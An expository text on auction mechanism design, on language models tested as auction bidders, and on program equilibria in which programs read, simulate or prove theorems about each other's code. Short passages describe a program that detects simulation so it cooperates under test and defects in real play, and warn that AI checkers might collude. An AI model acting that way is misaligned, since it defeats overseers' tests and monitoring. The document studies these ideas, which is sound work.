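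The two experiments found opposite relationships between reasoning ability and truthfulness. Medical students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more truthful, while higher scorers in Freer and colleagues' experiment were less truthful. Perhaps reasoning ability helps only those who use it to look for the dominant strategy, and misleads those who assume there must be a trick.

These rules have therefore only partly delivered the reduction in mental strain that Vickrey described, since many participants still try to strategise. But deferred acceptance limits the harm from these attempts. In the parents' experiment, no one gained by misreporting their preferences under it, and most misreports left the assignment unchanged. A version that works like a clock auction could help further, but for most sets of school priorities no obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance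 exists.

Some suspicion is also reasonable, because organisers have misunderstood their own rules. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) recalls that the organisers of the residency match once assured applicants that honesty was in their interest while using a version of the algorithm that protected the hospitals instead. When Google began to auction advertisements, it wrongly suggested that its format was strategy-proof and credited "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory". Google sold several advertising places at once, and each winner paid the next bid below their own. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks a day and the second 80, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $7 and $4. If all bid truthfully, the advertiser with the $10 value gets the top place at $7 a click and gains $300 a day. If she bids $6 instead, she gets the second place at $4 a click and gains $480 a day.

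### Language models as bidders

With language models, researchers can change the bidders while keeping the auction rule the same. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models in auctions that economists had already run with people. The table gives the average distance between actual bids and the bids that theory prescribes, as a percentage of the average prescribed bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published results.

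| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 |

How much a strategy-proof rule helps depends on who is bidding. Moving from the first rule to the second removes most of the error for people, GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before answering, gains little because it works out the correct shading by itself. Llama, a small model, does worse under the second rule, which is supposed to be easier. The experiment specified the number of rivals and the distribution of their values, which gave GPT-5 mini an advantage that real bidders lack.

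People mostly bid too much in second-price auctions, while the older models, GPT-4o and Gemini, mostly bid too little. Zhu and colleagues asked models to write a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin, which may explain the low bids. This strategy is sensible only if the winner pays her own bid, but GPT-4o's plans included it 66% of the time in first-price auctions and 68% of the time in second-price ones, so the model was barely responding to the payment rule.

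The four models in the main experiment had values of up to $49 and underbid by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average. An ascending clock reduced this to between $0.10 and $1.20. The clock worked about equally well whether or not a model's plan mentioned the rule of staying in while the price is below one's value.

Zhu and colleagues got a similar result by adding an explanation to the sealed-bid instructions. When they told the models that a bid determines whether one wins and not what one pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. When they asked the models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that discussed it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A model's plan is therefore poor evidence of whether it has understood the auction. The models may still have understood something, since a short plan may not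 show the computation behind a bid.

More capable models nearly always bid truthfully. Across GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error in second-price auctions was three cents, and many of the plans contained a correct proof that truthful bidding is dominant. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the payment rule without changing the auction. In the new text, the winner would pay a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by any other player. The two GPT-5 models bid as before, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans it treated the auction as first-price, correctly derived the equilibrium for that format, and bid accordingly.

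By the definition of understanding used here, a bidder that understood why honest bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction would have recognised that the same reason applied when the rules were reworded. Claude Sonnet 5 could, in effect, produce the proof on request, but it relied on a familiar phrase to recognise when the proof applied. A company that tests its bidding agent on one wording of the rules therefore learns little about how the agent will bid on a platform that words them differently.

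### What the designer has to know

When the rules do the strategic reasoning, any false assumption in them affects everyone who uses them. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that everyone knows such things as one player's beliefs about another's preferences. His criticism led to what economists now call the Wilson doctrine, the principle that a good rule should not depend on details its designer is unlikely to know. Unlike a first-price auction with automatic two-thirds shading, Vickrey's auction satisfies this principle, because its rule refers only to the bids.

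Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a designer who ignores this advice can let a seller capture the entire gain from trade when the bidders' values are correlated. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at $10 or $4, with equal chances, and their values match 80% of the time. In a second-price auction, a $10 bidder gains $6 when her rival is a $4 bidder, which happens 20% of the time, so she gains $1.20 on average, while a $4 bidder gains nothing.

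The seller now adds an entry fee that depends on the rival's report. A bidder pays $1.60 if her rival reports $10 and receives $0.40 if her rival reports $4. A $10 bidder expects to pay 0.8 × 1.60 − 0.2 × 0.40 = $1.20, which equals her expected gain. A $4 bidder expects to pay 0.2 × 1.60 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0. Neither bidder can influence her own fee, so reporting truthfully is still her best strategy, and the seller collects the bidders' entire gain on average.

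But the fees are right only for a match rate of 80%. If the true rate is 70%, a $4 bidder expects to pay 0.3 × 1.60 − 0.7 × 0.40 = $0.20 for an auction in which she gains nothing, so she stays away. Weak correlation also makes the payments very large. At a match rate of 51%, the same calculation requires a fee of about $75 and a refund of about $72, for a painting worth at most $10. Hardly anyone would accept such a bet, even if the seller had the probabilities exactly right. The mechanism is best read as a warning that the theory leads to unusable rules when it assumes the designer knows the bidders' beliefs precisely.

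Vickrey's auction also relies on the bidders dealing with one another only through the auction. Li states this assumption in a footnote, ruling out that one participant later sends another money or throws a brick through her window. If three bidders have values of $10, $7 and $4, the first could pay the second $1 not to bid. The price would fall from $7 to $4, the first bidder would gain $5 instead of $3, and the second would gain $1 instead of nothing. Strategy-proofness protects against lies by one bidder at a time, and here two act together at the seller's expense. Crémer and McLean's fees make collusion even more tempting. Two bidders who each value the painting at $10 but report $4 get it for $4 and collect two refunds, for a joint gain of $6.80. If they both told the truth, they would jointly lose $3.20.

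### Rules found by computer

Vickrey, Crémer and McLean worked out their rules by reasoning, so a reader can check why they work. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed having a computer find a new rule for each situation instead. The designer lists each participant's possible values, their probabilities and the goal, such as revenue. The computer then searches for the outcome and payments to assign to every combination of reports, subject to inequalities that ensure nobody gains by lying. For cases without payments, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best rule is NP-complete, a standard class of hard problems in computer science, if the rule must pick a definite outcome. If the rule may choose by lottery, ordinary linear programming finds the best one efficiently.

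The result is a table that grows quickly. Ten bidders with ten possible values each require ten billion rows. In 2019 Paul Dütting, David Parkes and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks that compute from the bids who gets what and who pays how much. During training, a second procedure searches for each bidder's most profitable lie. Economists call the profit from that lie the bidder's regret, and the training rewards revenue and penalises regret.

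Such a network is only approximately strategy-proof. Its designers can report that regret was small on average over the cases they sampled, but a bidder may find a profitable lie in a case they didn't sample. Michael Curry and colleagues showed in 2020 how to compute a proven limit on regret for a particular set of values, but that limit isn't guaranteed to hold for other sets.

Another kind of network guarantees exact strategy-proofness by producing a menu of goods and prices. Suppose one buyer values each of two goods at between $0 and $1, with every value equally likely. The menu that earns the seller the most on average offers either good for about $0.67 and both for about $0.86. The buyer reports her values and receives the entry that is best for her according to that report, so lying can't get her a better one. This holds at any prices, so they can be adjusted freely in training. Dütting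 and colleagues' network came very close to the optimal menu.

With several bidders, each bidder's menu may depend on the others' bids but not on her own. Two bidders may then choose the same painting. In 2024 Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and Parkes solved this problem by adjusting the prices after training until no clash could occur, which made the learned auction exactly strategy-proof. The following year they extended learned menus to a single buyer choosing among bundles of many goods, where there are too many possible bundles to list.

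Nobody can read these rules the way they can read Vickrey's. A designer can print the menu for any set of bids but cannot explain why one bundle costs $0.86 and another $0.91. The designer does understand why honest bidding is safe, and can predict that it will stay safe if the bidders change, because the proof depends on the menu format and not on the prices. The designer cannot be sure that revenue will hold up, because the network set its prices for the distribution of values it was trained on. If a network was only penalised for regret, both the safety of honest bidding and the revenue are in doubt when the bidders change.

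Even an exact guarantee covers only what bidders have reason to do, and the evidence from medical students and parents shows that what people actually do can be very different. Shah and colleagues suggest that panels of language models could help a designer compare auction formats before people use them. Older models such as GPT-4o do worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do, and they do better when the auction uses a clock. But GPT-4o bids too little in second-price auctions, while most people who make mistakes there bid too much, so its bids would mislead a designer who was tuning that format for people.

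## Programs that compare or simulate each other's source code

Vickrey's auction makes honest bidding the best strategy by changing what each bid earns. Another approach keeps the payoffs the same and lets each side inspect how the other will decide, as the code-reading programs did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That game's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 apply here too. In a program game, players submit programs that receive each other's source code and choose the players' moves. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player could gain by changing only their own.

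### Cooperating only with copies

Tennenholtz's example was a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2022) traces the same program back to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Two copies of CliqueBot score 2 points each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then scores at most 1, so a player facing CliqueBot does best by submitting CliqueBot too.

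Suppose one designer adds a comment to the code. The instructions are the same, but the texts now differ, so both programs defect and score 1. An extra space would have the same effect, as would rewriting the rule as "if different, defect; otherwise cooperate". In the lift, by contrast, the compiler could discard the engineer's comment without any passenger noticing.

Looser tests of the text have the opposite weakness, since a program can pass them and still defect. In Filan's interview *49* (2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

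During the game, CliqueBot only compares two strings of characters. The platform has to supply the code that will really run, since otherwise a player could show CliqueBot's code and run a program that defects. The understanding came earlier, when the designers agreed on one text and on what it should do. The same kind of check would have enforced a worse bargain just as firmly. Suppose the designers agree that one program will always cooperate and the other will cooperate 60% of the time, and that each will defect against anything but its agreed partner. The generous player averages 1.2 points and the other 2.4. The generous player can't gain by switching programs, because any other program would earn at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure while the other was punishing her.

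### Cooperating by simulation

A more flexible program would run the opponent's code, see what it does, and copy the result. But two such programs would call each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a biased coin. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with FairBot as its opponent, and do whatever it does.

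Suppose two FairBots meet, and the first one's coin flip leads it to simulate the second. The simulated program flips its own coin and may simulate the first in turn, and so on until a flip leads some program to cooperate without looking. The chance that the chain contains exactly *k* nested simulations is (1 − ε)^*k* × ε, which gives an average of (1 − ε)/ε. The chance that it is still running after *k* simulations shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It can end only when a program cooperates, and every program above that one copies the move, so both players cooperate.

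To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose a player submits some other program, which cooperates with FairBot with probability *p*. FairBot then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*. With these payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is worth 2 points, so the player's average score is

1 − *p* + 2*q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

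If ε is below 1/2, the score rises with *p*, and the player does best by always cooperating, for 2 points. If ε is exactly 1/2, the score is 2 whatever the player does, and if ε is above 1/2, the player does better by defecting. This is because FairBot matches a fraction 1 − ε of any change in the player's cooperation. The player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when FairBot cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile only if FairBot matches at least half of it.

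| ε | Average number of nested simulations | FairBot's score against constant defection | The defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

A smaller ε protects FairBot better but makes it slower. Filan objects that two FairBots waste most of this time repeatedly simulating each other. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer, which would move a little of the reasoning from the agents into the infrastructure.

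Comments and spaces no longer matter, because FairBot responds only to what the opponent does. The designers can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld shows that one of them can even choose zero, because the other program's random stopping will end the chain of simulations. Oesterheld also shows that FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

Simulation requires more from the infrastructure, however. The simulated opponent must behave as the real one will. A program that could tell when it was being simulated would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, scoring 3 every time. FairBot's coin must also be hidden from its opponent. An opponent that could read the coin could defect exactly when FairBot was about to cooperate without running a simulation, and cooperate the rest of the time, for an average of 2 + ε.

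FairBot's code doesn't represent the payoffs, so only its designer knows the limit on ε. In Oesterheld's version of the game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 points and the limit is 2/3. With ε = 0.6, the same code is safe in that game but rewards defection in the game used here.

FairBot also can't take into account who wrote its opponent. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3. This is a mistake against careless opponents, but Oesterheld described to Filan how an expert might pick at random from a series of programs. The simplest always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the simplest, and so on. If a program exploits the simplest one, the second will defect against it. Whether to exploit an unconditional cooperator therefore depends on facts about its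 author, which FairBot's designer may know but the code doesn't contain.

### When a third player joins

With three players, FairBot's obvious extension is to simulate both opponents whenever its coin tells it to look. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), explains why this fails. If ε is 0.1, each program starts 1.8 simulations on average, each of those starts another 1.8, and the tree grows faster than the coins can prune it. Let *f* be the probability that the whole tree ends. Either the coin stops it at once or both branches have to end, so

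*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The two solutions for the probability that the programs finish are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the smaller one applies, because the chance of finishing within any given depth starts below that value and never exceeds it. With ε = 0.1, the programs finish only one time in nine. With ε above 1/2, they would finish with probability 1, but more than half the time they would cooperate without examining each other.

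In some games, simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. It fails when punishment must target the right player. In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish only by moving 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds it defecting, player 2 may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 can't tell whom to punish.

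Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.04, the count is three, so the program is at step 3. It runs all three programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list. They are at step 2 without the first number, step 1 without the first two, and step 0 without the first three. At step 0 they act without simulating anybody, so no simulation can go deeper than three levels.

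The results resemble the record of a repeated game, with one round for each step, so a program can find out which program defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates. At step 3 the full tree contains 63 simulations, but only nine are distinct, and at step 10 it contains over a million, of which 30 are distinct. Unless the programs store and reuse results, their expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though they always finish.

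With this scheme, if ε is small enough, an equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. But the designers have to coordinate again. Their programs must use the same public source of random numbers and count steps in the same way, though their texts no longer need to be identical. If the designers choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but their play can no longer be analysed as a repeated game, as Oesterheld told Filan.

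Cooper and colleagues worked out what happens when the shared list of random numbers is removed but the programs stay nearly the same, which is a replacement test on the infrastructure. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14, unless both of the others have hired lawyers, and then everybody gets 9. Suppose his program defects three-quarters of the time, using private random numbers. Each of the other pirates simulates him with different numbers, sees him defect three-quarters of the time, and hires a lawyer when that happens. But their simulations are independent of each other and of what he really does, so when he defects, both have hired lawyers only nine times in sixteen. He averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than he would get by cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring lawyers,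 he still averages about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues proved, under a mild condition about halting, that programs relying on simulation alone cannot sustain full cooperation in the pirates' game without shared random numbers. In this case the infrastructure supplies those numbers, and neither cleverer agents nor cleverer designers can replace them.

### How much the players have to reveal

Firms rarely publish the full code of their agents, so it matters how much they must disclose for the agents to cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat the amount of disclosure as a design choice. They proved that disclosure achieves nothing if each player can always swap her program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. In that case, if neither player randomises over programs, the only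 equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

When testers can't see a program's code, the program can pass every test and still defect in the real game if it can tell the two apart, like the program that recognises when FairBot is simulating it. In experiments with a fixed set of programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about their opponents. They see this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might use the same information to collude.

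Programs can cooperate with very little information about each other if it is the right kind. In the 2022 paper *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are. In the paper's simplest example, a program consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

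If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers by a small amount *x*. This also widens the gap by *x*, so her probability of cooperating falls by 2*x* and her opponent's falls by *x*. She saves 2*x* points by cooperating less but loses 2*x* points because her opponent does too, so she gains nothing. Her opponent's probability falls by half as much as hers, which is the smallest response that will sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

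Small mismatches harm these players much less than they harm CliqueBot. Players with thresholds of 1 and 0.95 cooperate 95% and 90% of the time. But any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, and two players who settle on 0.4 cooperate only 40% of the time and average 1.4 points. So although the agent only compares two numbers, the designers still have to coordinate on a good threshold, and whoever reports the difference has to measure something that affects how the programs behave.

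Neural networks did not easily learn this kind of cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two randomly initialized networks that each learned the best response to the other usually ended in mutual defection. They reached partial cooperation after first being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random opponents.

### Selfish learning with coupled programs

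In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) derived how strongly two learning programs must depend on each other before selfish learning leads to cooperation. In their basic model, each player controls one number, θ₁ or θ₂. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂) and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The constant γ, called the coupling, sets how much each program responds to the other player's number. Each player repeatedly changes her own number slightly in whichever direction raises her own payoff.

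Both numbers start near zero, where each program cooperates about half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount *d*, her probability of cooperating rises by *d*/4 and her opponent's by γ*d*/4. This costs her *d*/4 points and brings in 2γ*d*/4, so she gains if γ is above 1/2. Once again, the other side has to match half of the change. For a general game, with payoffs *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector, the critical coupling is

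γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*),

provided the denominator is positive. Todorov and colleagues used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give 3/7, and their simulated learners switched from defection to cooperation close to that value. The learning rule was the same on both sides of the switch, and only the coupling had changed. Like the platform that fines defectors, the coupling makes cooperation pay for agents that do no more than follow their own interest.

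The formula describes only the direction in which learning starts. Todorov and colleagues limited θ to values between −5 and 5 and asked whether a player would gain by changing her θ when both players are at 5. With a coupling of 0.7, which is above the critical value, she gains about 1 point by jumping to −5, because her own cooperation falls to 18% while her opponent's falls only to 82%. A learner that moves in small steps may never discover this, but a designer who sets θ directly could. With a coupling of 1.5, the jump leaves her worse off because her opponent's cooperation falls to 8%.

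The model assumes that each player's number is fully visible and controls her program. If a player could display a 5 while running a program that ignored it, she would be back in the situation Duclaux and colleagues describe, where nothing she reveals constrains what she does. The players also need a way to acquire the coupling. When Todorov and colleagues let the learners adjust it themselves, those that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that started with no sensitivity to either number did not reliably learn to cooperate.

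## Programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

A program can also work out what its opponent will do without running it. If the opponent's only instruction is "cooperate", reading the code is enough to know that it will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Oesterheld later gave the same name to his simulating program, but here FairBot means the one that looks for proofs.

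FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It also cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

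### Löb's theorem

FairBot's proofs use Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and any string can be encoded as a number, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. For any sentence φ, let □φ be the sentence "some number encodes a proof of φ in PA". The symbol □ is called the provability operator. The notation PA ⊢ φ, by contrast, is a remark made from outside the system, that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is:

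if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can also prove φ. For example, if PA could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

The proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. A standard construction in logic supplies a sentence ψ for which PA proves

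ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ),

so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ. It can check its proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and the two together give φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
3. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
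4. PA can check this proof too, which gives □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let *A* be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The first program's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of *B*, so PA proves □*B* → *A*. In the same way it proves □*A* → *B*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each, and both programs would then cooperate. PA therefore proves

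□(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*),

and by Löb's theorem it proves "*A* and *B*". Both programs find a proof and cooperate, for 2 points each.

The argument looks circular but isn't, because it never assumes that either program cooperates. It needs only the fact that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation, which follows from the code. It also doesn't have to trace an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other, because a proof can refer to "any proof of this sentence" in a single line. A simulation has to reach the end of that chain before it returns an answer, which is why Oesterheld's program needs a coin flip to stop it.

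Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves is true, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will.

Two FairBots can also cooperate when their code differs, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent, a program whose moves depend only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. Such an agent makes the same move against any two opponents that PA can prove to behave alike. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is not a modal agent.

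Two FairBots can even use different axioms, provided the two systems share enough arithmetic. One might assume that PA is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, and they would still cooperate. But a FairBot needs true axioms to be safe from exploitation by every opponent. If an opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise, the FairBot that assumes inconsistency would "prove" that the opponent cooperates, and would cooperate with a program that in fact defects.

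### PrudentBot

Like Oesterheld's program, FairBot passes up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, takes it. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and scores 3 to CooperateBot's 0. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself, and it is unexploitable.

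PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so if PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

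PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats another agent. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent checks only how its opponent treats it, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such an agent, so it can't tell them apart.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. They do not claim that PrudentBot is the best possible program. Their TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes PrudentBot for defecting against DefectBot, and one can invent a program to punish almost any other trait.

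### Proofs that must fit within a limit

So far these are logical definitions, not programs that anyone could run. FairBot is supposed to defect if no proof exists, but in that case its search would never end, so it would never get to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considered a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two copies defect against each other.

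Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be the sentence "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". PA can prove from FairBot's code that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this situation. If PA can prove, for every *k*, that a sufficiently short proof of *p*(*k*) would make *p*(*k*) true, then *p*(*k*) provably holds for every *k* above some threshold. The limit on proof length can be any function that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*, assuming that checking a proof inside the system lengthens it by at most a constant factor. FairBot's limit of *k* characters grows fast enough.

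The logarithm appears because one general proof covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing in that number, which takes about log₂ *k* binary digits. Suppose the general proof has a million characters and applying it doubles the length. With a limit of 10 million, the result has about 2 million characters plus 24 digits for *k*, so it fits. Raising the limit to 10 billion adds only 10 more digits.

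The two programs can have different code and different limits on proof length. Critch proved that they cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it can find a proof that the other will. Each program allows somewhat longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists an explicit threshold for "large enough" in a specific proof system among the field's open problems. The time needed for the search is a more serious obstacle. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the simplest method, which is to try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10⁸⁰ strings of 40 characters, roughly as many as atoms in the observable universe. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so the designers can put the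 right proof first, and both programs will find it in a fraction of a second.

### Small changes that reverse the outcome

Critch and colleagues call the limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD seems kinder, because it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and around 95% predicted that both would fail to find a proof and defect. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs should cooperate.

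Both predictions are wrong if the limits are large. A proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem applies to the statement that they defect, just as it applies to the statement that two DUPOCs cooperate. In each case the proof exists, so the programs never use the default move that makes CUPOD look kind and DUPOC look suspicious.

The table shows how five such programs behave when the limit is large.

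| Program | Rule | Two copies | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless I can prove you cooperate | cooperate | cooperates |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless I can prove you defect | defect | cooperates |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if I can prove that my cooperation implies yours | cooperate | cooperates |
| DIMCID | Defect if I can prove that my cooperation implies your defection | defect | defects |
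| DIMDID | Defect if I can prove that my defection implies yours | defect | cooperates |

Critch and colleagues devised DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They set its game against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked it "easy", and answered that both programs cooperate. However, Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 that DIMCID defects against every opponent. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the implication it searches for and make it defect, so the prediction is self-fulfilling against any opponent. DIMDID, which instead defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's defection, does cooperate with CooperateBot.

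Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions may behave in similar ways. Two companies might cooperate only because neither knows enough to predict that the other will defect, and greater openness could then lead both to defect. They advise adopting a DUPOC-like policy before becoming more transparent. The comparison is an analogy, not an application of the theorem, since companies don't search for proofs in arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues wrote more cautiously that applying their own results to governments and corporations would not be straightforward.

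### What the computer-checked version settled

Duclaux and colleagues rewrote the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. One new result concerns DUPOC against CUPOD, a game whose outcome Critch and colleagues had conjectured but could not prove. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system in which the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. DUPOC defects and scores 3, while CUPOD cooperates and scores 0.

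Twelve programs can be paired in 78 ways, including each program with itself, and Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of these pairings. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. In these pairings, one program has to prove that another's search for a proof will fail. Even when no proof of up to *k* characters exists, proving that fact may take more than *k* characters.

PrudentBot runs into this difficulty because it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Barasz and colleagues dealt with this by adding an axiom, but a program with a limited search also needs a limit large enough for the proof. When both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit as its opponent's, it exploits CooperateBot, but it is unknown whether it cooperates with DUPOC or even with a copy of itself. A larger limit for its second search might solve the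 problem.

This qualifies an encouraging result from Oesterheld, who showed that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and his simulating program cooperate in every pairing, while CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. FairBot and the simulating program, for example, use entirely different methods. But a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would copy that move, so the prediction is again self-fulfilling.

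The result for PrudentBot requires an adjustment because the simulating program sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. If it does so 10% of the time, it also cooperates with DefectBot 10% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least 95% probability will therefore defect against the simulating program, while one that requires only 85% will cooperate. PrudentBot's designer therefore has to allow for other designers' use of randomness. Oesterheld also ignored limits on proof length, so his result does not settle what a PrudentBot with such limits would do.

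### Cooperation as collusion

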